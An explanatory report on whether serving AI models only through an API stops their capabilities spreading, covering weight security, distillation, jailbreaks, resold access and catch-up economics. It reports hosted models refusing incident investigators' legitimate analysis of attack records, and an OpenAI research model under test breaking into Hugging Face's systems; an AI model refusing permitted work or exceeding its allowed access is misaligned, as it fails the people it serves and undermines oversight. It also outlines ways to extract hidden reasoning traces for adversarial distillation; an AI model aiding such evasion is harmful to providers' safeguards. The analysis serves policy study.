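# Whether closed API release prevents the spread of AI capabilities

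## What closed API release is and what it is supposed to prevent

Closed API release means offering an artificial intelligence model over the internet while keeping the model itself on the developer's own servers. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send a request to someone else's computer and get an answer back. Anthropic and OpenAI offer Claude and the main GPT models this way, or through apps that reveal no more of the model than an API does. The alternative is to publish the model as a file that anyone can download, as the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have done with many of their models.

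Developers have commercial reasons to keep a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) to themselves. Some also cite safety, since people could misuse a model that can find flaws in software or help with laboratory work. They worry about capability proliferation, in which people the first developer did not choose gain the ability to do a task with AI. Closed release may not prevent this, because a capability can reach other people even if the model file never leaves the developer.

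### What stays on the server

A trained model consists mostly of its weights. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote a study of weight security for the research institute RAND, called them "just a very, very long series of numbers", SecurityWeek reported. Training sets those numbers. For OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, it adjusted 1.5 billion of them until the model could predict the next word across 40 gigabytes of internet text. The trained weights hold whatever the model has learned, and the computer runs the model by combining input text with them arithmetically to produce more text. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can do this without anything further from the developer.

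An API customer gets only the model's output, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, but the altered weights stay on those machines too. Since every request passes through them, the provider can check who is asking, filter requests and answers, limit the number of requests, keep a log and close an account. It can also repair or withdraw the model for all customers at once.

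A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, gives up nearly all of that control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that the developer loses the ability to restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. Two of these authors' organisations, the Chinese model developer Z.AI and the safety group Concordia AI, generally favour openness, so the list does not come from opponents of open release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues also point out that a company can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Sites that host model files can take them down, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count this as a real barrier for casual users, though it doesn't affect copies that people have already saved.

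Safeguards against harmful use, which include refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks, fare worst when a model's weights are released. Filters and account checks run on the provider's servers, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy. Refusal training is part of the weights, so the copy keeps it, but a user can undo it with further training. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of hardware and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

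### How the practice began

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version with 124 million weights, holding back the full model, its training data and its training code. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. During those nine months a few outside research groups studied the larger models, either under a legal agreement or through what *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) called a secure sampling interface, which was already close to an API.

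When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February, it conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work and openly publish it. It argued only that withholding the weights would limit who did so first and give people more time to discuss the consequences. In November, OpenAI released the full model, saying in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and that motivated actors could replicate language models without any release. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy once the smaller model had been published and the method described.

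In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a far more capable successor to GPT-2, only through an API. Access was at first limited to approved customers, and OpenAI reviewed each proposed application before it could go live. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. First, sales would pay for research. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that small firms would benefit more from a hosted service than from a copy of the model. Third, an API made it easier to respond to misuse, since the company could adjust or end access once it discovered a problem, for instance by cutting off spammers. None of the three reasons was that the API would stop others from building an equally good model.

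OpenAI's later statements had the same omission. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which the company said it gave outsiders API access so that weights, source code and other sensitive information would "remain controlled". Five months later, OpenAI (2024) defended hosted release to a US government agency studying open weights as a way to detect and stop abusers. In the same document, it predicted that the frontier capabilities of the day would "eventually proliferate widely".

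*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) charted release decisions from 2018 to 2022 and found that limiting or closing access to language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for the more powerful models and at large companies. Irene Solaiman, who wrote the paper while at the AI company Hugging Face, had earlier been the first author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report.

### Custody, use and exclusivity

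People who say that closed release "keeps a model under control" may mean any of several things. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, drew the distinction on which the others rest. A model is a file that people can copy, and it is also a tool that people can use, and an API lends out the tool without handing over the file, much as a keycard opens some rooms of a building. Shevlane accordingly separated controls on use from controls on modification and reproduction. The latter group needs splitting once more, because stealing a developer's file and building an equally good model are different events, and a measure that stops one may do nothing about the other. That leaves three objects of control:

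- **Custody** of the model file: who holds the weights.
- **Use** of the hosted model: who can send it requests, and which requests it will fulfil.
- **Exclusivity**: whether anyone else can obtain an equal model, by whatever means.

Closed release has its best public record in keeping model weights secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers. But Solaiman records that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service. The developer had meant to publish them anyway, so the case is a poor guide to how well a company guards weights it never intends to publish.

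GPT-2 shows how a developer can keep a model's weights private and still not be the only one with such a model. In August 2019, only OpenAI and a few partners under contract had the full weights. Yet OpenAI reported in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Guarding the original weights more closely would not have stopped these groups, because they had trained their own models.

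At the time of that August post, other laboratories had the capability, but nobody had yet published a full-size model for the general public to use. Public access depended on what those groups chose to do. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and meant to publish it, but decided against it after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. A capability can therefore spread to some people well before others, and after the first replication the original developer no longer decides when the rest get it.

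### Four ways a capability gets out

If someone stole the weights, every form of control would fail at once. Most of the evidence concerns four other ways capabilities can spread, none of which involves taking the weights.

The most disputed of them is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Someone sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce similar answers to similar prompts. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and they can also use the teacher's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. An outsider using an API usually gets only the text. Distilling a model against its provider's rules, typically through disguised access, is called adversarial distillation. According to *Adversarial Distillation*, a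 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, how capable the student becomes depends partly on how many outputs its makers can collect and how much computing power they have for training.

Some outputs teach a student model more than others. Many recent models write out a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. A bare answer to a hard mathematics problem gives the student only the conclusion, while a trace also gives it a method to imitate. Most providers now hide the full trace, partly for this reason. The Forum describes several ways around this: prompting the model to explain its steps, giving it someone else's reasoning to correct, or asking it to grade an answer and justify the grade. Honest customers might do any of these things too, which makes detection hard. The Forum worries more that the student may pick up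 the teacher's skill at a task such as writing code but little of its safety training. This seems plausible, since a collection of successful coding answers contains few refusals for the student to learn from.

Another route is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse, perhaps by disguising a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. A late 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put sophisticated attackers' success rate at around 50% when they had ten attempts. A jailbreaker gets one or more answers, but the model stays on the provider's server, where the provider may notice the attempt and close the account.

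Stolen or resold access gets around the account checks. Customers identify themselves to an API with a key, a secret string of characters, and anyone who has the key can use the owner's allowance. Solaiman noted in 2023 that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their credentials. Grey-market services called transfer stations also resell access to foreign AI models and hide who the user is. The provider's log then records the reseller or the theft victim rather than the person using the model. Ordinary customers in a country the provider doesn't supply can use this kind of access, and so can people running a distillation campaign.

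Lastly, rivals may catch up using their own researchers, data and chips. The usual measure is the lag between the first closed model to reach a level of performance and the first open-weight model to reach it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag measures how long exclusivity lasted but not why it ended, because a model trained on a rival's outputs can have the same test scores as one developed independently.

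Jailbreaks and stolen access are failures of control over use, while distillation and independent progress end exclusivity. Much of the public argument confuses the two, and a company can lose either control or exclusivity even if nobody else has its weights.

### What would count as working

How well a closed API limits the spread of capabilities depends on what it is compared with. It gives outsiders much less than open weights do, but more than no release at all, because they can train on the model's outputs or steal accounts that have access to it. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind at first did not release some of their models, including Imagen and Gopher, even through an API, but rivals can still catch up with a model that is kept private.

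At most, closed release could deny a capability, for as long as it matters, to the people the developer wants to exclude. OpenAI's stated aim with GPT-2 was only delay. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to "buy time" to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Three months may be plenty to repair a known software flaw but far too little to change how laboratories screen orders for DNA.

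Closed release might also make a capability more expensive to acquire. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. An open-weight release gives the resulting model to everyone. Without one, a rival who distils a closed model or trains one from scratch must pay for computing power and staff, and perhaps for thousands of disguised accounts. These expenses will deter only some people. In assessing GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into people with little skill or money, competent programmers able to build a malicious product, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. An amount that a lone amateur can't afford may be trivial for a state, so evidence about one kind of abuser is of little use for judging another.

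A capability can also spread with or without its safeguards. A hosted model's refusals and filters still apply, however imperfectly, to people who use it through resold accounts. But if someone trains another model on its outputs and publishes the weights, the new model may not have those safeguards.

Finally, closed release can give the developer a record of use and a way to cut someone off. The standard example comes from OpenAI's 2024 comment, which reports that the company and Microsoft found state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to assist their operations, and disrupted them. OpenAI argued that with downloadable weights, the same hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without ever coming into contact with the developer. This is a company's account of its own success, but the mechanism is sound, within limits. Someone who loses an account can download an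 open-weight model the same afternoon, so the ban hinders them only to the extent that the substitute is worse.

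## Theoretical arguments about how long a capability stays exclusive

Most writers on both sides of the debate over closed release accept that outsiders will eventually have an equally capable model. They disagree about how long that will take, who will have to wait, and how much a developer's control over its service matters once people can get a substitute elsewhere.

### The case for keeping the model on a server

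Shevlane's argument for hosting begins with the problem with publishing only part of a model. Instructions for making or running a technology serve both good and bad purposes, so a developer can't disclose just enough for the good ones. Microsoft researchers tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to get text from it. Shevlane points out that users who found substitute code online had full use of the model, while the rest couldn't use it at all.

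A hosted service allows finer distinctions between uses, because the developer can monitor, change and withdraw it. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it allowed, those it banned and those it judged case by case. For example, it was wary of open-ended chatbots but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. To counter distillation, Shevlane proposes limiting how many queries each user can send. This assumes the developer can tell its users apart, since one person could otherwise get around the limit by opening many accounts.

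In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) applied similar reasoning to future models that might help people build biological weapons or attack infrastructure. They argued that publishing a model is irreversible and can make its safeguards trivial to remove. For example, deleting one line of code was enough to disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter. They also argued that cost would deter few people. They estimated that the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta published, cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train but only about $4 an hour to run, and a few answers might be enough for a serious attack.

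Openness has often made ordinary software safer, because outsiders find flaws and automatic updates spread the fixes. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that this probably wouldn't carry over to AI models, because developers often don't know how to repair a model's flaws, and a user who wants a dangerous function has good reason to refuse the update that removes it. Some of their evidence also counts against relying on hosting. Researchers had used the weights of open models to compute strings of characters that get past a model's refusals, and the same strings worked on the hosted models GPT-4, Bard and Claude, so a developer's control over how its model is used depends partly on what other developers publish.

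Even Seger and colleagues, who argued for restriction, were arguing for delay. They recommended against publishing some highly capable models "at least initially", and expected that publication might become safe as defences improved.

### The case that hosting promises too much

Critics of the open-closed distinction say it hides how much access a hosted model gives and how little a published one may give. Solaiman replaced it with a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through an app or web page, API access, downloadable, and fully open, including training data and code. Even a model that users can only query can leak information, as when outsiders used a testing tool to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API.

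People may be unable to run an openly released model even if they can download it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the example of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, eleven days after opening hosted access. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that resources, ease of use and usefulness are better guides to outcomes than release status. A small criminal group might do more harm with a cheap API account and a working jailbreak than with model weights it can't run.

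A second objection concerns what open weights are compared with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) asks how much risk open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models or older tools such as web search, and calls this marginal risk. To estimate it, an analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added harm, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining assumptions. The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

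In their own two trial assessments, they rated the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and an API provider would struggle to tell attackers from legitimate testers. They rated it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, since users can tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone. The low rating is now too old to rely on, as it dates from February 2024, when they knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model to find flaws. In July 2026, as Commey recounts, an OpenAI research model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

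The method has held up better than the rating. It requires anyone who calls an API safer to show how well that API's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their framework doesn't cover risks nobody has thought of yet. Defenders of restriction can fairly reply that an irreversible step deserves more caution when the analyst may have missed something.

The third objection, which Helen Toner made in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is that a fixed capability, such as enough help for a novice to attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it. Toner distinguished restricting a fixed capability from restricting the frontier, meaning whatever the best model can do at the time, which grows more expensive to reach. She argued that anyone trying to deny a fixed capability to terrorists indefinitely would have to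 monitor ever smaller computers, with ever less success. Nuclear controls had an easier task. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes their partial success to weapons makers' need for enriched uranium, a physical material.

Toner proposed treating the gap between frontier and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare by securing infrastructure, screening DNA orders or stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had also called for adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that the spread of AI gets harder to control as the number of developers grows. Toner supports keeping new models private for a while to lengthen the buffer, but admits that it could still be too short.

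Supporters and critics of restriction disagree less than their slogans suggest. Supporters can answer that delay was their goal, and that the first months matter most because no one has yet built defences. The critics' best answer is that a delay protects people only if someone uses it to build those defences, and that the same restriction may slow the defenders. Both arguments depend on how many months the restriction delays each group.

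### Why an old capability gets cheaper

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) set out the economics behind Toner's distinction. A developer spends money on compute, the processing work needed for training, and gets a model with a certain level of performance. Better chips buy more compute per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from the same compute. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

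Pilz and colleagues derived two effects from this. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year, which helps the leader too. They illustrated both with a large laboratory, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first, none of them can build a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the laboratory becomes able to build one, followed by the company and eventually the individual. By then, the laboratory has moved well beyond X.

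Whether that lead protects anyone depends on the capability. A laboratory with a stronger model might find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In biology the lead may not help. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. The lead can also shrink when better performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model can improve very little on that task.

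The simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that people can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relaxed each assumption. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and now keep many of their methods secret, which lengthens the wait for followers. If the weights are published or stolen, the wait ends at once. An API lets people who couldn't afford to build a capability use it under the developer's rules. Pilz and colleagues did not work out what happens when API customers train their own models on the API's answers, but a short calculation can include this.

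### How long a follower has to wait

Suppose a leader spends an amount C to reach some level of performance for the first time, and the cost of reaching that same level then falls by a factor g every year. After t years it is C divided by g to the power t. A follower whose budget is C/k can afford the model once the cost has fallen by a factor of k, which takes

t = ln k / ln g years,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

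With g = 3 and k = 10, the follower arrives after 2.1 years. If training on the leader's outputs (distillation) cuts the necessary budget to a fifth, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget can do what would otherwise take half of it. k is then effectively 2, and the wait drops to about 0.6 years. These inputs are illustrative. In particular, the fivefold saving is an assumption, and only experiments can show how much capability distillation transfers.

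Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's budget and the follower's, it grows much more slowly than the ratio itself. At g = 3, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits 4.2 years, twice as long as one with a tenth. The fivefold saving shortens both waits by about 1.5 years. A rival with a third of the leader's budget would otherwise wait one year, so the saving removes its budget barrier entirely. The rival still needs time to collect the outputs and train the model, which the formula leaves out.

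Changes in spending and secrecy also affect the wait. If the follower with a tenth of the budget doubles its spending every year, the wait falls from 2.1 years to 1.3. If secrecy limits outsiders to a twofold yearly improvement while the leader improves threefold, the wait rises to 3.3 years. It is doubtful that secrecy could slow outsiders that much. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which favours securing algorithms and data, expects outsiders limited to open-source knowledge to be "perhaps several months behind the frontier".

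### Current estimates of g

The figure of 3 comes from older evidence. It matches a widely used 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress by Ho and colleagues. That estimate was based on models from 2012 to 2023 and left out the later stages of training, which now account for much of a model's skill. The figure of 3 also leaves out cheaper chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which would raise g to 3.9 and shorten the wait from 2.1 years to 1.7.

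Newer estimates of the fall in training compute are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of a factor of about 6 a year, or about 9 for frontier models alone, with a range from 3 to 40. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) focuses on followers. It tracks the least compute that anyone had used to reach each of several test scores between 2023 and 2025. It finds that this fell by a factor of 16 or about 60 a year, depending on how the results are averaged, and forecasts a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

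The table applies the formula to rates across this range. The last column also applies to a follower that has a tenth of the leader's money and cuts its costs fivefold through distillation.

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Wait with 1/100 of the budget | Wait with 1/10 | Wait with 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years | 0.4 years |
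| 10 | 2.0 years | 1.0 year | 0.3 years |
| 20 | 1.5 years | 0.8 years | 0.2 years |
| 50 | 1.2 years | 0.6 years | 0.2 years |

All of these rates are uncertain. Epoch AI notes that researchers often don't know how much compute a company used, that each trend is based on few models, and that developers can train for the tests. The catch-up analysis is especially noisy, with results for individual score levels ranging from about 2 to about 30,000 a year. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable for this reason, but still forecast a roughly thirteenfold fall over the next year on the same measure. A rate well above 3 is therefore plausible for followers, though less so for tasks unlike the tests.

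Combining a g of 10 or 20 with a further fivefold saving also risks counting distillation twice. Epoch AI thinks that better training data, including data written by other models, accounts for much of the measured progress, and the catch-up figures include models that may have learned from a stronger one. The last column is safest for the lower rates, which mostly reflect other kinds of progress.

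Small developers may benefit less than any of these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI reports that in one of the paper's comparisons, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Those experiments were far smaller than any commercial training run, so the exact pattern may not hold at the frontier. If it does, a well-funded rival would catch up faster than the formula implies, and an amateur more slowly.

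### Who has to wait

An amateur doesn't need to train a model if someone richer publishes a suitable one. How long most people wait for a capability therefore depends on the budget of the best-funded developer willing to release weights. This seriously limits what any one company can achieve by keeping its own model closed.

Commey's welfare model uses the time different groups wait for an adequate substitute. Each group obtains one at some yearly rate, which is the sum of the rates for separate routes. Suppose, hypothetically, that distillation, theft, resold access and independent development each have a rate of 0.25 a year. The total is then 1 a year, and the average wait is one year. A developer that stopped distillation completely would lower the total to 0.75 and lengthen the average wait to sixteen months. Closing one route helps, but not in proportion to the effort if the other routes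 stay open.

Restriction may then delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers. In Commey's baseline case, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. A year after a closed release, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. Publishing the weights at the start would have increased defenders' access more than sophisticated attackers' access. But it would have increased access most for opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get the capability. If the model instead assumes that defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers, publication mainly helps the attackers.

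Commey reports that after the intrusion at Hugging Face, the company's investigators first sent the attack records to commercial API models, which refused to analyse them because they contained real attack code. The investigators completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. The incident shows that safeguards on a hosted model can obstruct the people they are supposed to protect, though one case is not enough to tell how often this happens. A provider could also arrange special access for such teams.

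Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent controlled access came out best in 18.3% of them, but the share varied from 7.7% to 32.3% when Commey narrowed or widened the range of inputs. Commey chose the inputs for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities. Commey also treats the waiting times of attackers and defenders as independent, although a single open-weight release would end both. The calculation is more useful for identifying what nobody has measured, including how quickly capable attackers find substitutes and how many attackers would gain the capability only through a public release.

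### What each side should expect to see

If closed release does much to keep capabilities exclusive, open-weight models should trail closed ones by long enough for defenders to act, and the lag should grow when developers hide reasoning traces, close suspicious accounts or stop publishing their methods. If falling costs and independent research matter more, the lag should stay short and these measures should barely affect it. The clearest test is how long followers take to reproduce capabilities that the leader never offered to anyone. They should take longer than usual if they depend on copying, but about as long as usual if they rely on their own research.

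If Shevlane and Seger et al. are right, providers should also be able to detect a worthwhile share of misuse, and people who lose their accounts should become less dangerous. If instead a capability stays exclusive only until substitutes appear, a ban should do little to limit what those people can do.

Testing Toner's argument instead requires checking whether defenders use the lag, for instance to fix software flaws that the next open-weight models could exploit.

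## Controlled experiments on training a model from another model's outputs

The more ability a student model can gain from its teacher's text, the sooner a rival can catch up through distillation. Researchers can measure this gain by training a student on a teacher's outputs and comparing it with the same model before training, or with a copy trained another way. Such experiments on chatbots date from early 2023, and the results changed sharply once the outputs included reasoning.

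### From prompts to a trained student

A developer who wants a student model to get better at repairing software first needs prompts, perhaps several hundred thousand faulty programs, each with a request to fix it. The prompts limit what the student can learn, because the teacher model demonstrates only the skills it uses to answer them. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that prompts are now often the hardest part to get, especially ones that come with a working environment in which the student can practise later.

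The developer sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the corrected programs, along with any reasoning traces it can get. It then filters the results. It can run each program and discard those that fail, or check answers to mathematics problems against known solutions. When no simple test exists, it can ask a capable model, possibly the teacher again, to find errors and duplicates.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the student's weights to make the saved answers more probable. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training reduces this quantity:

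loss = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and p(yₜ) is the probability the student assigns to it given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student assigns it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

Most developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The student attempts each problem many times, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Fine-tuning first helps because a student that already solves some of the problems has more successes to learn from.

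The developer needs a way to judge which attempts succeeded. A few lines of code can check a sum. *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (Remler and Hayum, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, gives the harder example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language, where only a very capable model could judge whether every feature still works. A developer can use the teacher as the grader, so the student learns from the teacher's verdicts without copying its answers. Lambert doubts this helps rivals much, because model graders are messy and running the strongest models over so many attempts costs too much.

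### What an API customer doesn't get

Someone who holds the teacher's weights can train a student on more than text. At each position the teacher computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain more than 100,000, and then picks one. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to match the whole list:

loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ q(v) ln p(v)

where q(v) and p(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v at position t. A teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%. From the list, the student learns the answer and also that Sydney is a more reasonable mistake than Oslo. An API customer usually sees only "Canberra". Some APIs return a few of the highest probabilities, and a customer could estimate others by asking the same question hundreds of times, but a long answer has thousands of such positions.

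A newer method also depends on those probabilities. The student writes its own answer, and the teacher scores every token of it, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole attempt. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nvidia used more than ten specialised teachers in this way for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. Alibaba's Qwen3 developers report that the method took about a tenth of the chip time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. An API that returns only the teacher's own text can't support this method, because the customer needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. The customer also can't see the teacher's internal states, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token, which a student can also learn to match.

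Closed release therefore denies rivals some efficient ways of training from a closed teacher, leaving them with fine-tuning on its text. They can still use the efficient methods with any open-weight teacher, and Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from.

### Copies of ChatGPT in 2023

Fine-tuning on a closed model's text became popular in March 2023 with Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with 175 human-written tasks and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 instructions with answers. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model from Meta, which has 7 billion weights. The API calls cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a small blind comparison by the project's own members, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. On this evidence, Taori and colleagues described the two models'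 behaviour as similar but called the evaluation preliminary.

Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether such copies were as good as they looked. They gathered ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from the sharing site ShareGPT, so this set required no API queries. They fine-tuned students with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion weights on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better.

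Standard tests gave very different results. Gudibande and colleagues measured performance on exam questions in many subjects, short programming problems and factual questions. Imitation didn't improve the base model's performance on any of these and sometimes made it worse. Using a larger base model improved performance, but training on more conversations didn't. In one example, the student answered a technical question with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong, which a non-expert crowd worker could easily miss.

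A narrower experiment in the same study worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 factual questions with answers, modelled on those in one of the tests, and trained a student model on these alone. Its accuracy on that test rose substantially and approached ChatGPT's. The study therefore showed that a modest number of miscellaneous conversations couldn't turn a weak base model into a strong general one, not that distillation fails in general. The researchers concluded that doing so would take either far more data or a better base model. Later developers had both, as well as reasoning traces.

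### Traces in place of answers

In early 2025 a group led by Niklas Muennighoff at Stanford showed with a model called s1 that 1,000 traces could be enough to train a reasoning model. The group selected 1,000 questions from about 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and collected a reasoning trace and an answer for each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. It then used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

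The group tested s1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. The original model had solved 8 of the 30 problems. After fine-tuning it solved 15, and 17 when the researchers made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Training on all 59,000 examples instead gave 16, so the other 58,000 added little. A thousand worked solutions are too few to teach a model much new mathematics. More likely, they taught s1 to reason at greater length using what it had already learned in Alibaba's training.

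DeepSeek had shown the same thing on a larger scale in January 2025. It trained its reasoning model R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, then used R1 to write training data for smaller models. According to the newsletter TheSequence (2026), DeepSeek used ordinary fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, filtered for correctness and readability, to train six open-weight Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. It used no reinforcement learning on these smaller models.

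Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares four of the Qwen students with R1 on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each.

| Model | Weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion in use at a time | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
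| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only a fraction of them for each token, so the largest student in the table is a much smaller model than the second column suggests. The gap between a student and R1 depended on the test. The 7B student scored only 4.5 points below R1 on MATH, but 24 below on AIME and 22 below on GPQA. The smallest student did little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing, which makes sense if those questions need scientific knowledge that a small model can't store.

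Epoch AI describes this as distillation with access to the teacher's token probabilities, but TheSequence and Hugging Face describe training only on the text R1 generated, which matches DeepSeek's own account. The difference matters for closed release because, if text was enough, a customer could have done the same with any hosted model that returned its full reasoning traces.

As a control, DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-weight base model by large-scale reinforcement learning, without a teacher. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the one distilled from R1. Training on R1's outputs had therefore provided something that large-scale reinforcement learning alone did not.

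### Why the 2023 result no longer held

The traces themselves account for part of the change. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a Qwen2.5 student with 1.5 billion weights scored 6.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when trained on answers alone and 74.9% when trained on full traces. The gap probably overstates the difference in underlying ability, because a model trained to reply with a bare number also stops writing out its working, and small models do badly at arithmetic without written steps.

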